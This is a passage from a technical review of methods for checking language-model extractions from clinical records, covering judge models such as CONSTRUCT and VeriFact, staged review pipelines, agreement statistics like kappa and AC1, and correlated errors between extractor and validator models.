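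The fixed values also limit the final field scores. A field that passes every check receives (1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.95, and one that fails every check receives 0.05. A hospital that set its acceptance threshold at 0.97 would send every field to a reviewer, unless calls 4 and 5 had timed out. Goh and Mueller designed CONSTRUCT to detect errors, and they avoid the term "confidence score" partly because people associate it with calibration. Users have to recalibrate the scores on labelled extractions before they can read 0.95 as a 95% chance that a field is correct.

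### How well CONSTRUCT finds errors

Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT on output from five models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The four datasets cover financial news and filings, messages containing personal data, insurance claims, and small data tables for which the model has to report facts such as the number of rows. None of the datasets is clinical. GPT-4.1-mini scored all the output, including that from the stronger models.

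CONSTRUCT had the highest AUROC for whole outputs on every dataset and with every extractor. The average token probability varied widely between extractors and was unavailable for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For single fields, CONSTRUCT consistently did better than a conventional judge model, even one with a separate call for each field. CONSTRUCT can also give a low score to a field that the extractor wrongly left empty. For example, GPT-4.1-mini extracted "us" as a location and no company from the sentence "Crestview could sell its stake in us", and CONSTRUCT gave the empty company field a score of 0.05.

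The removal tests suggest that each of the five calls contributes a little. A relative loss of 5.7% would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.85. Adding more calls improved AUROC by less than 1%, so extra calls probably stop being worthwhile at around five.

Goh and Mueller used different prompts for CONSTRUCT and for the conventional judge models they compared it with, so some of CONSTRUCT's advantage may come from the wording and not from combining five calls. They adapted the conventional prompt from one for rating chatbot replies. It contains instructions to give a rating from 1 to 10 and to consider helpfulness, depth and creativity, which have little to do with whether a date is right. CONSTRUCT's prompts describe the extractor as untrustworthy, call for strictness and mention missing values. A fairer comparison would use a separate call per field with equally strict wording.

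The insurance claims dataset may also have been small, since every published accuracy figure for it is consistent with 30 documents of four fields each. If so, GPT-5 got 9 outputs right and 21 wrong, and an AUROC based on so few outputs would be uncertain by roughly ±0.2. With only four fields, a separate call per field would also take fewer calls than CONSTRUCT, which saves calls only on longer forms.

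Goh and Mueller (2025) report in *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs* that this kind of scoring has 25% greater precision and recall than other methods. Both researchers work at Cleanlab, which sells such scoring and published the report on its website. The code and the benchmark are public, so a hospital can repeat the test on its own documents.

### When most fields are right but most documents are wrong

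The same benchmark shows how different an extractor's accuracy can look when evaluators count documents instead of fields. An output counts as correct here only if all its fields are correct. These are the results for GPT-5 on the three extraction datasets, with a last column that shows what to expect if every field had the same error rate and errors were independent:

| Dataset | Fields | Fields correct | Documents fully correct | Expected if errors were independent |
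|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 56 | 97.9% | 46.0% | 30% |
| Financial text | 7 | 94.9% | 70.0% | 69% |
| Insurance claims | 4 | 76.7% | 30.0% | 35% |

On the personal data, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right but made at least one error in more than half of the documents. With 56 fields per document, a 2.1% error rate averages 1.2 errors per document. If these errors were spread at random, only 30% of documents would have none (0.979^56). The actual share of error-free documents is higher because errors cluster, and faulty documents average about 2.2 wrong fields.

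Empty fields also inflate the figure for single fields. In Goh and Mueller's sample message about a course fee, only 4 of the 56 fields have a value, so a program that left every field empty would get 52 of them right, or 93%. The form at CL4Health is also mostly empty, so the same program would get most of its fields right too.

Which figure matters depends on how the hospital uses the data. A registry that counts tumour sizes needs only that field to be right, while a doctor who relies on a patient's complete medication list needs every entry to be right. Whether errors are counted by field or by document also affects how much review a score can save. Goh and Mueller describe workflows in which people handle 1–5% of cases and the language model handles the rest. On the personal data, if the scores ranked errors perfectly, reviewing the lowest-scoring 5% of fields would catch every error,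 since only 2.1% of fields are wrong. Reviewing the lowest-scoring 5% of documents would still let 49 of every 100 documents through with an error.

### False alarms and reviewers' time

When errors are rare, even a fairly good validator raises mostly false alarms. If 1% of items are wrong and the validator wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones, it will raise about ten false alarms for each real error it finds. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second check could reduce the false alarms. Its system looks for mistakes in radiologists' own reports, such as a finding on the left in one section and on the right in another, rather than in extracted facts, but it faces the same problem.

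They ran three versions on 1,000 American reports. In the first, OpenAI's o3 searched for errors and screened out false alarms in a single prompt. In the second, the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano first removed headers and other material outside the findings and conclusions. In the third, GPT-4.1-nano also cleaned the report this way, but o3 listed possible errors in one call and re-examined them in another. Doctors then reviewed every flagged report.

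| | Single prompt | Cleaned report, single prompt | Cleaned report, separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports flagged | 191 | 164 | 88 |
| Reports with a real error | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Share of flags that were right | 6.3% | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Model cost | $9.72 | $6.85 | $5.57 |
| Radiologist's time, at one minute per report | $905 | $777 | $417 |

The last row uses the study's pay estimate of $4.74 a minute. The separate check cut false alarms from 151 to 74 without losing any real errors that the second version had found, but about five in six flags were still false. Because the doctors did not review unflagged reports, nobody knows how many errors all three versions missed.

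The costs suggest that saving money on the judge model is usually a mistake when a specialist reviews its output. The models cost less than $10 in total, and the separate check saved about $360 of a radiologist's time compared with the second version. A few more calls per document would be cheap if they removed false alarms at a similar rate. The model bill matters more for a project that extracts data from hundreds of thousands of documents and can review only a few hundred.

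### VeriFact: checking against the whole record

The judge models described so far check an extraction against the document it came from. VeriFact, developed at Stanford, checks clinical text against the rest of the patient's record. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, tested it on the part of a discharge summary that tells the story of a patient's stay in hospital. It works in four steps:

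1. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, rewrites the text as single statements, such as "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock."
2. The same model splits the patient's other notes into single facts, which a program stores in a searchable database with their dates and the type of note they came from.
3. For each statement, the program retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best version.
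4. The model, now acting as the judge, compares the statement with those facts and labels it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed", with a reason.

The verdict on the statement about septic shock is "Not Supported" because, according to the retrieved facts, the patient was intubated for a procedure. "Not Addressed" means that the record does not mention the matter. VeriFact gives no confidence scores with its verdicts, so it can sort statements into groups but cannot rank them within a group.

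The test used the records of 100 intensive-care patients. Each had two summaries, one by the original doctor and one by Llama, and the researchers split both into full sentences and, separately, into single claims. Twenty-five clinicians labelled the resulting 13,290 statements, three for each statement. The work took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per label. A majority vote, with discussion where all three disagreed, gave the reference standard. For the summaries that Llama wrote, the agreement was:

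| | Single claims | Full sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Between clinicians | 88.5% | 84.7% |
| Best VeriFact version with the reference standard | 88.8% | 92.7% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task because 92.7% is higher than 88.5%, but the first figure is for sentences and the second is for single claims. The comparison also has the flaw described earlier for radiology and pathology reports, because only the model's answers are compared with the consensus. VeriFact's verdicts were still close to the clinicians' majority view on this kind of text.

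Most statements in these summaries were true to the record, which makes high agreement easier to reach. The clinicians agreed only 34% of the time on single claims from Llama's summaries that at least one of them had labelled "Not Supported". A two-to-one split counts as one-third agreement when averaged over pairs, so all three can rarely have agreed that a claim was unsupported. A validator trained or tested on such labels therefore has the least reliable ones for the claims most likely to be wrong.

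VeriFact did worse on the summaries that doctors wrote. After the researchers merged the two negative verdicts, "Not Supported" and "Not Addressed", it agreed with the reference standard on 79.2% of individual claims and 78.5% of sentences. The doctors had drawn on conversations and notes from other wards, neither of which is in the research database. When the record did not mention something, VeriFact tended to answer "Not Supported" where clinicians chose "Not Addressed".

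The number of retrieved facts affected the results more than any other setting, and agreement was still rising at 50 facts, the most the hardware allowed. A judge that receives too few facts may reject a true statement because the evidence for it is elsewhere in the record. Splitting text into claims also causes errors. From a sentence listing several tests and diseases, the model produced the claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which such a scan could never show. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) found that models vary greatly at this step, with Gemini producing relevant and correct facts and Llama 3 producing fewer and less consistent ones. An extraction pipeline doesn't need to split its own output, because each extraction is already a single fact, but it would still have to split the record.

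Checking against the whole record and checking against one document can each catch errors that the other misses. A judge that reads only the note with the outdated line "stopping dobutamine" should approve an extraction from it, while VeriFact might retrieve a later note about the restart and reject the extraction. But if an extractor misreads today's X-ray report as "pneumonia: present" and the patient had pneumonia last month, VeriFact might find last month's note and approve the error. A new finding can also fail the check against the whole record because no earlier note mentions it. When a field should describe one particular report, that report is the right evidence to check it against.

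VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true. If doctors have copied an old mistake from note to note, the retrieved facts will repeat it, and each copy will support the wrong statement. VeriFact does not check for omissions.

These figures come from a January 2025 preprint, and a revised version appeared in *NEJM AI* that December. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) provides the final 13,070 statements with verdicts from nine open judge models, so other researchers can compare judges on the same evidence.

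### Trained validators

Developers can train a validator on examples of correct and incorrect output instead of prompting a general model. Kumar's classifier, trained on token probabilities from business invoices, is a small validator of this kind. The fuller version of that system also uses how much two different model calls agree on a value, and adding this signal improved the results more than any other step. Running the same extraction prompt five times improved AUROC but not the choice of fields to send to a reviewer. CONSTRUCT also varies its calls, by wording its five prompts differently.

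A language model can also serve as the trained validator. *EviGen* (2026) presents one for explanations of clinical predictions, such as why a patient is at risk of dying. The validator checks each reasoning step in an explanation against evidence from the patient's record. The researchers created training examples by inserting errors into correct explanations, such as clinical claims that the evidence does not contain. They also reworded many of the correct steps so that the model could not learn to spot errors from the phrasing alone. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough for a hospital to run itself, to label each step as correct or as a particular kind of error.

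The score for a step is the probability that the model gives to "correct", and the score for the explanation is the product of its step scores. A product falls faster than a harmonic mean as steps are added. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a product of 0.60, which is the chance that all ten are right if the scores are calibrated and errors are independent.

The validator named the right one of five error types for 88.2% of the steps it flagged, a figure that excludes errors it missed. Inserted errors may be easier to find than those a model makes by itself. The researchers also tested the validator on explanations that Llama 3.1 70B wrote unaided, but a judge model decided which were faithful, so that test measures agreement between two models. Training on data with many inserted errors can also make scores too low in practice, where errors are rarer.

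Medical training does not by itself make a model a better validator. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) tested how well several models find conflicts between clinical notes and the structured tables in the same patients' records. MedGemma 27B, which Google trained for medicine, did no better than general reasoning models such as Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task requires comparing times and values across tables, and reasoning skill seems to matter at least as much for this as medical knowledge.

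Goh and Mueller argue against trained validators on practical grounds. Training requires labelled data and computing equipment, and each new extractor makes different and often subtler errors, so developers must retrain the validator. A prompted judge works immediately, and its owner can improve it by switching to a better model. The companies they surveyed did not want the extra work of training.

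This argument is strongest for a large validator trained on one extractor's mistakes. Refitting a small classifier like Kumar's takes little computing, though someone still has to label about a thousand fields. Training on inserted errors avoids most of the labelling, because the program that inserts them can record which examples it changed. A validator trained this way may also transfer better to a new extractor, since it was not trained on the old one's mistakes. However, *EviGen* used it only on explanations, so its performance on extractions is unknown.

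A prompted judge can start working without labelled data, but the hospital still needs a labelled sample to set the acceptance threshold, and a fresh one whenever either model changes. A new extractor can upset the calibration of the judge's scores by changing the share of correct extractions, as described earlier. Replacing the judge model also changes the scores, so a threshold chosen for the old one may let through far more errors or far fewer. The labelled sample would also reveal errors that both models make, which the judge's scores cannot.

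## Rules, text matching and staged review

Rules and text matching cost almost nothing per extraction, far less than a judge model or a human reviewer. A pipeline can therefore run them on everything, send only the doubtful extractions to a judge model, and leave people the few that the judge model can't settle. With three stages, the average cost per extraction is

cost = c₁ + q₁c₂ + q₁q₂c₃

Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs of one check at each stage, q₁ is the share of extractions that reach stage two, and q₂ is the share of those that reach stage three. Suppose rules are free, a judge model costs one cent and a reviewer costs $2. If 20% of extractions reach the judge model and 10% of those reach the reviewer, the average cost per extraction is 4.2 cents, and the reviewer accounts for 4 cents of that. However, an error that an early stage accepts never reaches the later ones.

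Schwethelm and colleagues applied the same ordering to extraction. Fixed rules extracted the values from some sections of a discharge summary, such as the patient's condition on leaving hospital, and a language model was used only if the rules left some text unexplained. This saved €321.24, or 14.5% of what the language model would have cost on its own. The doctors who checked the dataset did not review the rule-based extractions, on the grounds that rules are predictable and easy to inspect. But a faulty rule repeats its mistake in every note with the same wording, so a small sample of its output would have been worth checking.

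### Three cheap checks

A phrase rule accepts or rejects an extraction according to the words it contains. A plausibility check tests whether a value is possible and whether it fits the other values in the record. A grounding score measures how closely the extraction matches some passage of the source text. Each has a typical blind spot, as these invented examples show:

| Check | An error it catches | An error it misses |
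|---|---|---|
| Phrase rule that rejects "denies" | The extractor copies "denies alcohol abuse" into the diagnosis field | The extractor copies only "alcohol abuse" from the same sentence |
| Plausibility check on tumour size | "230 cm" | "3.2 cm" where the report has "2.3 cm" |
| Grounding score | "Opioid use disorder, severe", from a note that reads only "consult completed" | "Alcohol use disorder, severe", from a list of past illnesses |

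Developers can also apply phrase rules directly to the note. *medspaCy* with *ConText*, an established rule-based tool, searches for the names of findings and then for nearby words that negate them or place them in the past. *VERGE* compared this tool with its own pipeline of language models on 4,033 pairs of a clinical note and a finding, such as rectal bleeding. The tool's precision was 0.846, nearly the same as the 0.849 of the full pipeline, which used Llama 3.1 8B, but its recall was lower, at 0.613 against 0.702.

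To compute a grounding score, a program usually compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings typically have hundreds of numbers. The program slides a window along the note, compares the text in each window with the extraction, and keeps the best match:

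grounding score = the highest value of cos(extraction, window) over all windows

This method can match paraphrases, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", but it cannot distinguish a current diagnosis from an old one. Suppose a note contains "history of alcohol use disorder, severe, resolved 2015" and the extraction is "alcohol use disorder, severe". If the window is as long as the extraction, one window contains the same words and scores 1. "History of" and "resolved 2015" are outside that window, so they cannot lower the score. As with the relaxed matching rules described earlier, a "no" just before the matched words may not lower the score either.

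An extractor can also quote real text that doesn't support its answer. In one of *VERGE*'s examples, the extractor marked abdominal pain as present and accurately quoted a sentence about bright red blood from the rectum. Of the 367 claims that *VERGE*'s validator sent back for correction, 222 had failed the judge model's check of clinical validity, and at most 67 had a grounding problem. In 189 cases, some of which overlap with these, the extractor answered "no" but a search of the note found evidence of the symptom. Text matching alone would have missed most of these problems.

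### Nearly a million notes from Veterans Affairs

Mahbub, Dams and colleagues (April 2026), in *A Multi-Stage Validation Framework for Trustworthy Large-scale Clinical Information Extraction*, combined phrase rules, grounding scores, a judge model and an expert in one pipeline. They looked for diagnoses of substance use disorder in 919,783 notes on 178,467 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Every patient had a visit in January 2023 with a diagnosis code for such a disorder. The codes are incomplete, partly because coding rules restrict uncertain diagnoses and partly because doctors avoid a stigmatizing label. When an extraction has no matching code, the extraction may be wrong or the code may be missing.

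The extractor was Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024. The researchers chose its prompt by testing several on 923 notes that an expert had labelled. The best prompt had the model reason step by step without worked examples. It scored 0.900 on relaxed F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. Adding one or two examples to a simpler prompt slightly lowered F1, perhaps because the notes used as examples mentioned unusually many disorders.

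The extractor searched each note for 11 categories of substance, which makes about 10.1 million combinations of note and category. It produced text for 622,551 of them. The table follows these extractions through the pipeline:

| Group | Number | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by phrase rules | 81,368 | No review reported |
| Removed by grounding score | 9,457 | People inspected some, but the study gives no count |
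| Kept, with a matching diagnosis code | Part of the remaining 531,726 | Comparison with the code only |
| Kept, without a matching code | Extractions from 80,006 notes | Judge model, and an expert for 100 notes |

The phrase rules required each extraction to contain at least one phrase from a list that included "disorder", "abuse", "withdraw" and the names of substances. They rejected any extraction that contained a phrase from a second list, which included "history", "denies", "rule out", "years", "treat" and "discuss". The researchers made the rules strict because a missed diagnosis leaves the patient's codes unchanged, whereas a false diagnosis of addiction can lead to the wrong treatment and stay in the patient's record for years.

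Strict rules also discard correct extractions. "Opioid use disorder, severe, in treatment" is a current diagnosis, but it contains "treat", so the rules as published would remove it. They removed 22% of the opioid extractions and only 6% of those for cocaine, perhaps because doctors often treat opioid addiction with medication and may mention the treatment beside the diagnosis in their notes. The list also contains "patch", "gum" and "lozenge", which would remove a nicotine diagnosis if the extractor copied the replacement product with it.

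The grounding score used a window as long as the extraction, which moved along the note one character at a time. The researchers removed extractions that scored below 0.65, a threshold they chose by looking at the distribution of scores, not by testing it against labels. They describe the number of removals as stable across thresholds, which is true for caffeine but not for alcohol, the largest category. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 increased removals from 400 to 414 for caffeine and from 972 to 2,270 for alcohol.

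When a note contained almost nothing, such as "see admission note", the extractor sometimes invented a disorder for every substance, and grounding caught this failure. About 400 such notes, with 11 invented disorders each, would account for nearly half of everything the grounding score removed. A rule to skip very short notes before extraction could have prevented many of these errors.

Together, the rules and the grounding score removed 14.59% of the extractions. Mahbub and colleagues treat this figure as an estimate of how much of the raw output was spurious, but they report no labelled sample of the removed extractions, so it is not a measured error rate. If 10% of the extractions that the phrase rules rejected were correct, the pipeline lost more than 8,000 valid diagnoses. An expert could have estimated the share that were correct to within about five percentage points by reviewing 300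 of these rejected extractions.

### The judge model and the expert

The judge model was gpt-oss-20b, an open model that is larger than the extractor and comes from a different developer. It reviewed an extraction only if the visit had no diagnosis code for that substance. It labelled each extraction correct or incorrect and supplied a correction where needed. Under strict scoring, which gives credit only for extractions that the judge model left unchanged, F1 was 0.774 overall, ranging from 0.845 for alcohol to 0.576 for inhalants. In many of the errors, the extractor had mistaken an old or templated mention for a current diagnosis, which grounding cannot detect.

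A clinical psychologist then reviewed 100 of these notes, chosen at random. The psychologist and the judge model agreed on 87.67% of the extractions without a matching code. Mahbub and colleagues also report a score of 0.80 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement.

AC1 and the better-known Cohen's kappa have the same form:

agreement beyond chance = (Pa − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Pa is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree by luck. The statistics differ only in how they estimate luck. Let π be the share of extractions that a rater calls correct, and suppose it is the same for both raters. Then

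kappa: Pe = π² + (1 − π)²

AC1: Pe = 2π(1 − π)

Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 extractions. They both call 88 correct and 2 wrong, and they disagree on 10. They agree on 90%, and each calls 93% correct. Kappa's estimate of chance agreement is 87%, the rate expected if both raters said "correct" 93% of the time at random. That leaves little room for agreement above chance, so kappa is only 0.23. AC1's estimate of chance agreement is 13%, so AC1 is 0.89. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that AC1 avoids it because its estimate of chance agreement can never exceed 0.5.

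Mahbub and colleagues preferred AC1 because they expected far more "correct" labels than "incorrect" ones, but the imbalance on the uncoded extractions seems to have been moderate. The expert and the judge model agreed on 87.67% of these extractions, with an AC1 of 0.80. If both labeled about the same share "correct", that share was about 74%, and kappa would be about 0.68.

The choice of statistic matters for a validator because its job is to find errors. In the invented example, the two raters called 12 extractions wrong between them, but agreed on only 2 of those. AC1 is still 0.89, and kappa is a better indicator of this disagreement. Under the same assumption as before, the VA judge model and the expert would both have rejected roughly 60% of the extractions that at least one of them rejected.

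The study describes an AC1 of 0.80 as "substantial" agreement. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, caution against this kind of wording because the usual verbal scale was made for kappa, and AC1 tends to be higher than kappa on the same ratings when one label dominates. The study's other main figure, an AC1 of 0.91, covers all 11 categories in the 100 notes, including the many for which the extractor found nothing. Agreement is easy when a note doesn't mention a category, such as inhalants.

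The judge model was also somewhat more lenient than the expert. On the 100 notes, the extractor's relaxed F1 was 0.819 against the judge model's labels and 0.783 against the expert's, so an evaluation that relied on the judge model alone would have overstated the extractor's performance. The comparison is based on a small sample and a single expert.

### Agreement with diagnosis codes

The extractor found something in 390,081 notes, and the judge model read 80,006 of them, about a fifth. For the rest, the pipeline took a matching diagnosis code as sufficient confirmation. But a code can be wrong in the same way as an extraction. If a doctor copies an old diagnosis into today's note and also selects its code, the extraction and the code will match even if the patient recovered years ago.

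Agreement between codes and extractions is also a weak measure for rare disorders, because visits where neither source recorded the disorder count as agreement. Agreement was 99.91% for inhalants and 75.28% for alcohol, but only 0.07% of patients had an inhalant code, so an extractor that never reported an inhalant disorder would have scored about as well for inhalants.

The judge model did not examine cases where a visit had a code but the extractor found nothing. In some of these cases the extractor missed a fact, and in others no note supports the code. The study can separate the two only in the 100 notes where the expert also reviewed the empty categories.

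### Predicting later specialty care

The researchers also tested the extractions without using labels. If the extracted diagnoses were real, they reasoned, they should predict which patients would later attend a specialist addiction clinic. Between February and April 2023, 28.89% of the patients did. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) predicted attendance from the codes, from the extractions, or from both:

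| Information used | AUROC, all patients |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes | 0.76 |
| Extractions | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.84 |

The extractions carried information that the codes lacked. The comparison does not show that the extractions were more accurate, because the two sources differed in their level of detail. Each code entered the model as a yes or no for a broad class of substance. The extractions entered as weighted words, which could include "severe" or "in remission", and severity probably affects who goes to a specialist.

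A wrong extraction can also be a good predictor. A patient whose alcohol problem ended two years ago may still be more likely than others to attend an addiction clinic. If the extractor recorded that old problem as a current diagnosis, the error would improve the prediction of clinic attendance.

For alcohol, Mahbub and colleagues repeated the test on 7,014 patients who had an extraction but no code. The extractions reached an AUROC of 0.67, close to the 0.70 for patients whose codes and extractions agreed. Codes alone necessarily scored 0.50 because nobody in the group had one. The extractions' score is reasonable evidence that they were not mostly noise, but the comparison group is hard to interpret. They describe it as 144,867 patients with both a code and an extraction for alcohol, which would be 81% of all patients, yet only 55.40% had an alcohol code. The group may also include patients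 for whom neither source recorded the disorder.

### CLUES: passing on the uncertain cases

In the VA pipeline, a missing code triggered a closer look. Many extraction tasks have no codes to compare with, but a pipeline can use the model's uncertainty instead. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-linked and uncertainty-based staged framework for phenotype validation using large language models*, did this with CLUES, a framework that classifies stroke-related hospital stays from imaging reports. The data covered 1,739 patients at 24 Korean hospitals from 2011 to 2022, with physicians' labels as the reference standard.

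CLUES computes entropy from the model's confidence values and accepts a case if the entropy is low. In stage one, the prompt contains no worked examples, and the program averages the results of an ensemble. Uncertain cases go to stage two, where the prompt includes examples retrieved from the cases with low uncertainty. People review the charts of those that remain uncertain. These are the results for the 1,072 test cases:

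| | Stage one | Stage two |
|---|---|---|
| Cases received | 1,072 | 565 |
| Cases accepted | 507 | 280 |
| Weighted F1 of accepted cases | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Cases passed on | 565 | 285 |
| Weighted F1 of cases passed on | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Entropy separated easy cases from hard ones well in both stages. People had to review 285 charts, or 27% of the total. That is a 73% reduction in manual review, slightly less than the 75% that Lee and colleagues state.

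The cases accepted in stage two were much less reliable than those accepted in stage one. If F1 is roughly the share of cases that were right, stage one accepted about 30 errors among 507 cases, and stage two accepted about 50 among 280. A registry that needed high accuracy could drop stage two and review all 565 uncertain charts, which would double the reviewers' work and remove more than half of the accepted errors.

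F1 for the whole framework rose from 0.840 after stage one to 0.878 after stage two and 0.955 after chart review. The last figure includes the 285 cases that people settled, so it describes the finished dataset and not the cases accepted without review. The 0.94 and 0.82 in the table describe those cases better.

### When uncertainty is a poor guide

Even a small share of uncertain cases can be too many for people to review. *Validating LLM-Based extraction of clinical events* (Martínez-Alcalá, Peñaranda-Navazo and colleagues) describes a system that searches a Spanish database of more than 2 billion health records for suicide, suicide attempts and suicidal thoughts. The researchers used more than 70 text patterns to help find relevant records for training. A small, fast classifier labels each record and sends any below a confidence threshold to a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B, or to a person.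 It sent 9% of records for this second check. Across 2 billion records, that would be 180 million, which the researchers consider unfeasible to review manually, so they suggest adding another layer of language models.

Uncertainty can also be a poor guide to errors. *VERGE* tested entropy for finding symptoms that the extractor had wrongly marked as absent. It flagged 571 "no" answers, of which 53 (9.3%) were wrong. The published precision and recall imply that about 6% of all "no" answers were wrong, so the flagged answers were only moderately more likely to be wrong than average. A further check of the flagged answers recovered 5 missed symptoms and added 35 false ones. High entropy mostly marked notes that were hard to interpret, whether or not the extractor had read them correctly.

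In the main design of *VERGE*, the validator and a correcting model exchange a claim for up to five rounds, and the claim goes to a person if the answer is still changing. Of the 4,033 claims, 59 went to a person for this reason and 2 more because of technical errors, or 1.5% in total. The published results imply about 297 wrong answers, so even if all 61 escalated claims were wrong, about 236 errors, or roughly four in five, would have passed without human review.

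### CMR-EXTR: three quality scores in one

CMR-EXTR extracts 52 values from a heart-MRI report, most of them measurements such as the volume of a heart chamber. It combines plausibility checks with repeated runs to give each value a confidence score, which is the unweighted average of three parts.

The distribution score measures how far a value v lies from the mean μ in published reference data, relative to the standard deviation σ:

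distribution score = exp(−½ × ((v − μ) / 6σ)²)

The factor of 6 makes this check very loose, so a value six standard deviations from the mean still scores 0.61. A stricter check would flag many correct values, because people who need a heart scan often have abnormal hearts.

The stability score compares three runs of the model with a little randomness. For each pair of values, the program computes

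similarity = exp(−2 × |v₁ − v₂| / (v₁ + v₂))

and averages the three results. The consistency score uses the same formula to compare a value with the one that other fields imply. For example, the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, equals the stroke volume divided by the volume of the full chamber. The system has 22 such formulas.

Suppose that a report gives a stroke volume of 90 ml, a full volume of 150 ml and an ejection fraction of 60%. With an invented reference mean of 62% and standard deviation of 6%, two wrong extractions would score as follows:

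| Extracted ejection fraction | Distribution | Stability | Consistency | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| 55% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The system's cut-off is 0.7, so a person would review the first error but not the second. Nobody has calibrated these scores, so 0.97 is not a probability. A low consistency score can also reveal a mistake in the original report. A judge model that only compares the extraction with the report would miss that mistake.

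Some fields have no reference range and appear in no formula, so the program sets both of those parts of the score to 0.7. The confidence score for these fields then depends entirely on agreement between the three runs. If all three give the same wrong value, the field scores (0.7 + 1 + 0.7)/3 = 0.8 and passes.

The researchers used the score to prepare training data. A large model, GPT-OSS-20B, extracted the values from 1,100 reports at Ohio State University, and people reviewed the values with a confidence score below 0.7, which were fewer than 1% of the total. The researchers then used the corrected data to train a much smaller model, based on Llama 3.2 1B, that a hospital can run offline. In samples of 100 values from each side of the cut-off, 42% of those below it were wrong, compared with 1% of those above it.

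This is good discrimination, but most of the errors could still lie above the cut-off. Among 10,000 values, at most 100 would score below 0.7, and about 42 of those would be wrong. If 1% of the other 9,900 are wrong, reviewers would never see those 99 errors. The 1% is a rough estimate because it comes from one error in a sample of 100, and the true number of unseen errors could be anywhere from a few to about 500.

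The two samples also can't be used to assess the finished small model on its test reports. That model made 40 errors across all 220 test reports, but the low-scoring sample alone contains 42, so the sample must include other output, perhaps from the large model. The share of the small model's errors that a cut-off of 0.7 would catch is therefore unknown. Of the small model's 40 errors, 20 were values taken from another field and 15 were omissions.

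The reference answers used in the test are also unclear. The study describes no manual labelling apart from the review of low-scoring values, and the test reports come from the same set of 1,100 reports. If the large model's unreviewed answers served as the reference, the 99.65% accuracy partly measures how well the small model imitates the large one, and any mistake the two models shared would count as correct.

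## Errors the two models share

Using a second model to validate extractions makes sense if it reads the same text as the extractor, so that it can notice a mistake, and if it makes its own mistakes on different cases. Under these conditions the two models will seldom be wrong together, so their agreement is good evidence that an extraction is right. A judge model reads the same text by design, but whether it makes mistakes on different cases needs testing. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because both models read the same ambiguous phrases. If "pneumonia cannot be excluded" leads the extractor to write "present", it may also lead the judge model to approve "present".

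Suppose 900 of 1,000 extractions are right and the validator accepts 95% of those. The result then depends on how many of the 100 wrong ones it rejects:

| | Rejects 70% of wrong extractions | Rejects 30% of wrong extractions |
|---|---|---|
| Right extractions accepted | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong extractions accepted | 30 | 70 |
| Share of accepted extractions that are right | 96.6% | 92.4% |

Without a validator, 90% of the extracted facts would be correct. Both columns can describe the same validator if it rejects 70% of the errors in a test set but only 30% of the errors this extractor makes.

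### Why planted errors can flatter a validator

Developers often test validators on errors they plant by altering correct output, because this saves labelling. But a planted error, such as "left" changed to "right", may not be plausible to a language model. The extractor's own errors are plausible to at least one model, since the extractor produced them instead of the right answer after processing the text. A validator with similar tendencies may well make the same errors.

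In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that check academic citations, GPT-5.1 detected 85% of planted alterations but only 66% of false citations produced by language models. In the example above, those rates would mean accepting 15 and 34 wrong extractions, respectively. The gap was wider in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), which trained small models to recognise and correct inserted errors in toy tasks such as multiplication and Sudoku. The Gemma and Llama models did more than 40 percentage points worse on naturally occurring errors than on inserted ones.

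A milder version of the problem appears in radiology. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), judge models found most of the false findings that researchers had inserted into reports. On a second set, in which experts had marked the errors, most judges counted too many errors in reports with fewer than six and too few in reports with more. The two sets also differ in other ways, so the use of inserted errors may not fully explain the difference in results.

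Tests with planted errors are more informative when they also include the correct version of each case. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted errors into 416 records of AI agents working with patient data and gave both versions to six open models to judge. When the models saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records. If the test had included only faulty records, these false alarms would have been missed and the models would have seemed better at detecting errors than they were.

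### How often models are wrong together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so some agreement above the random rate is to be expected. But the overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

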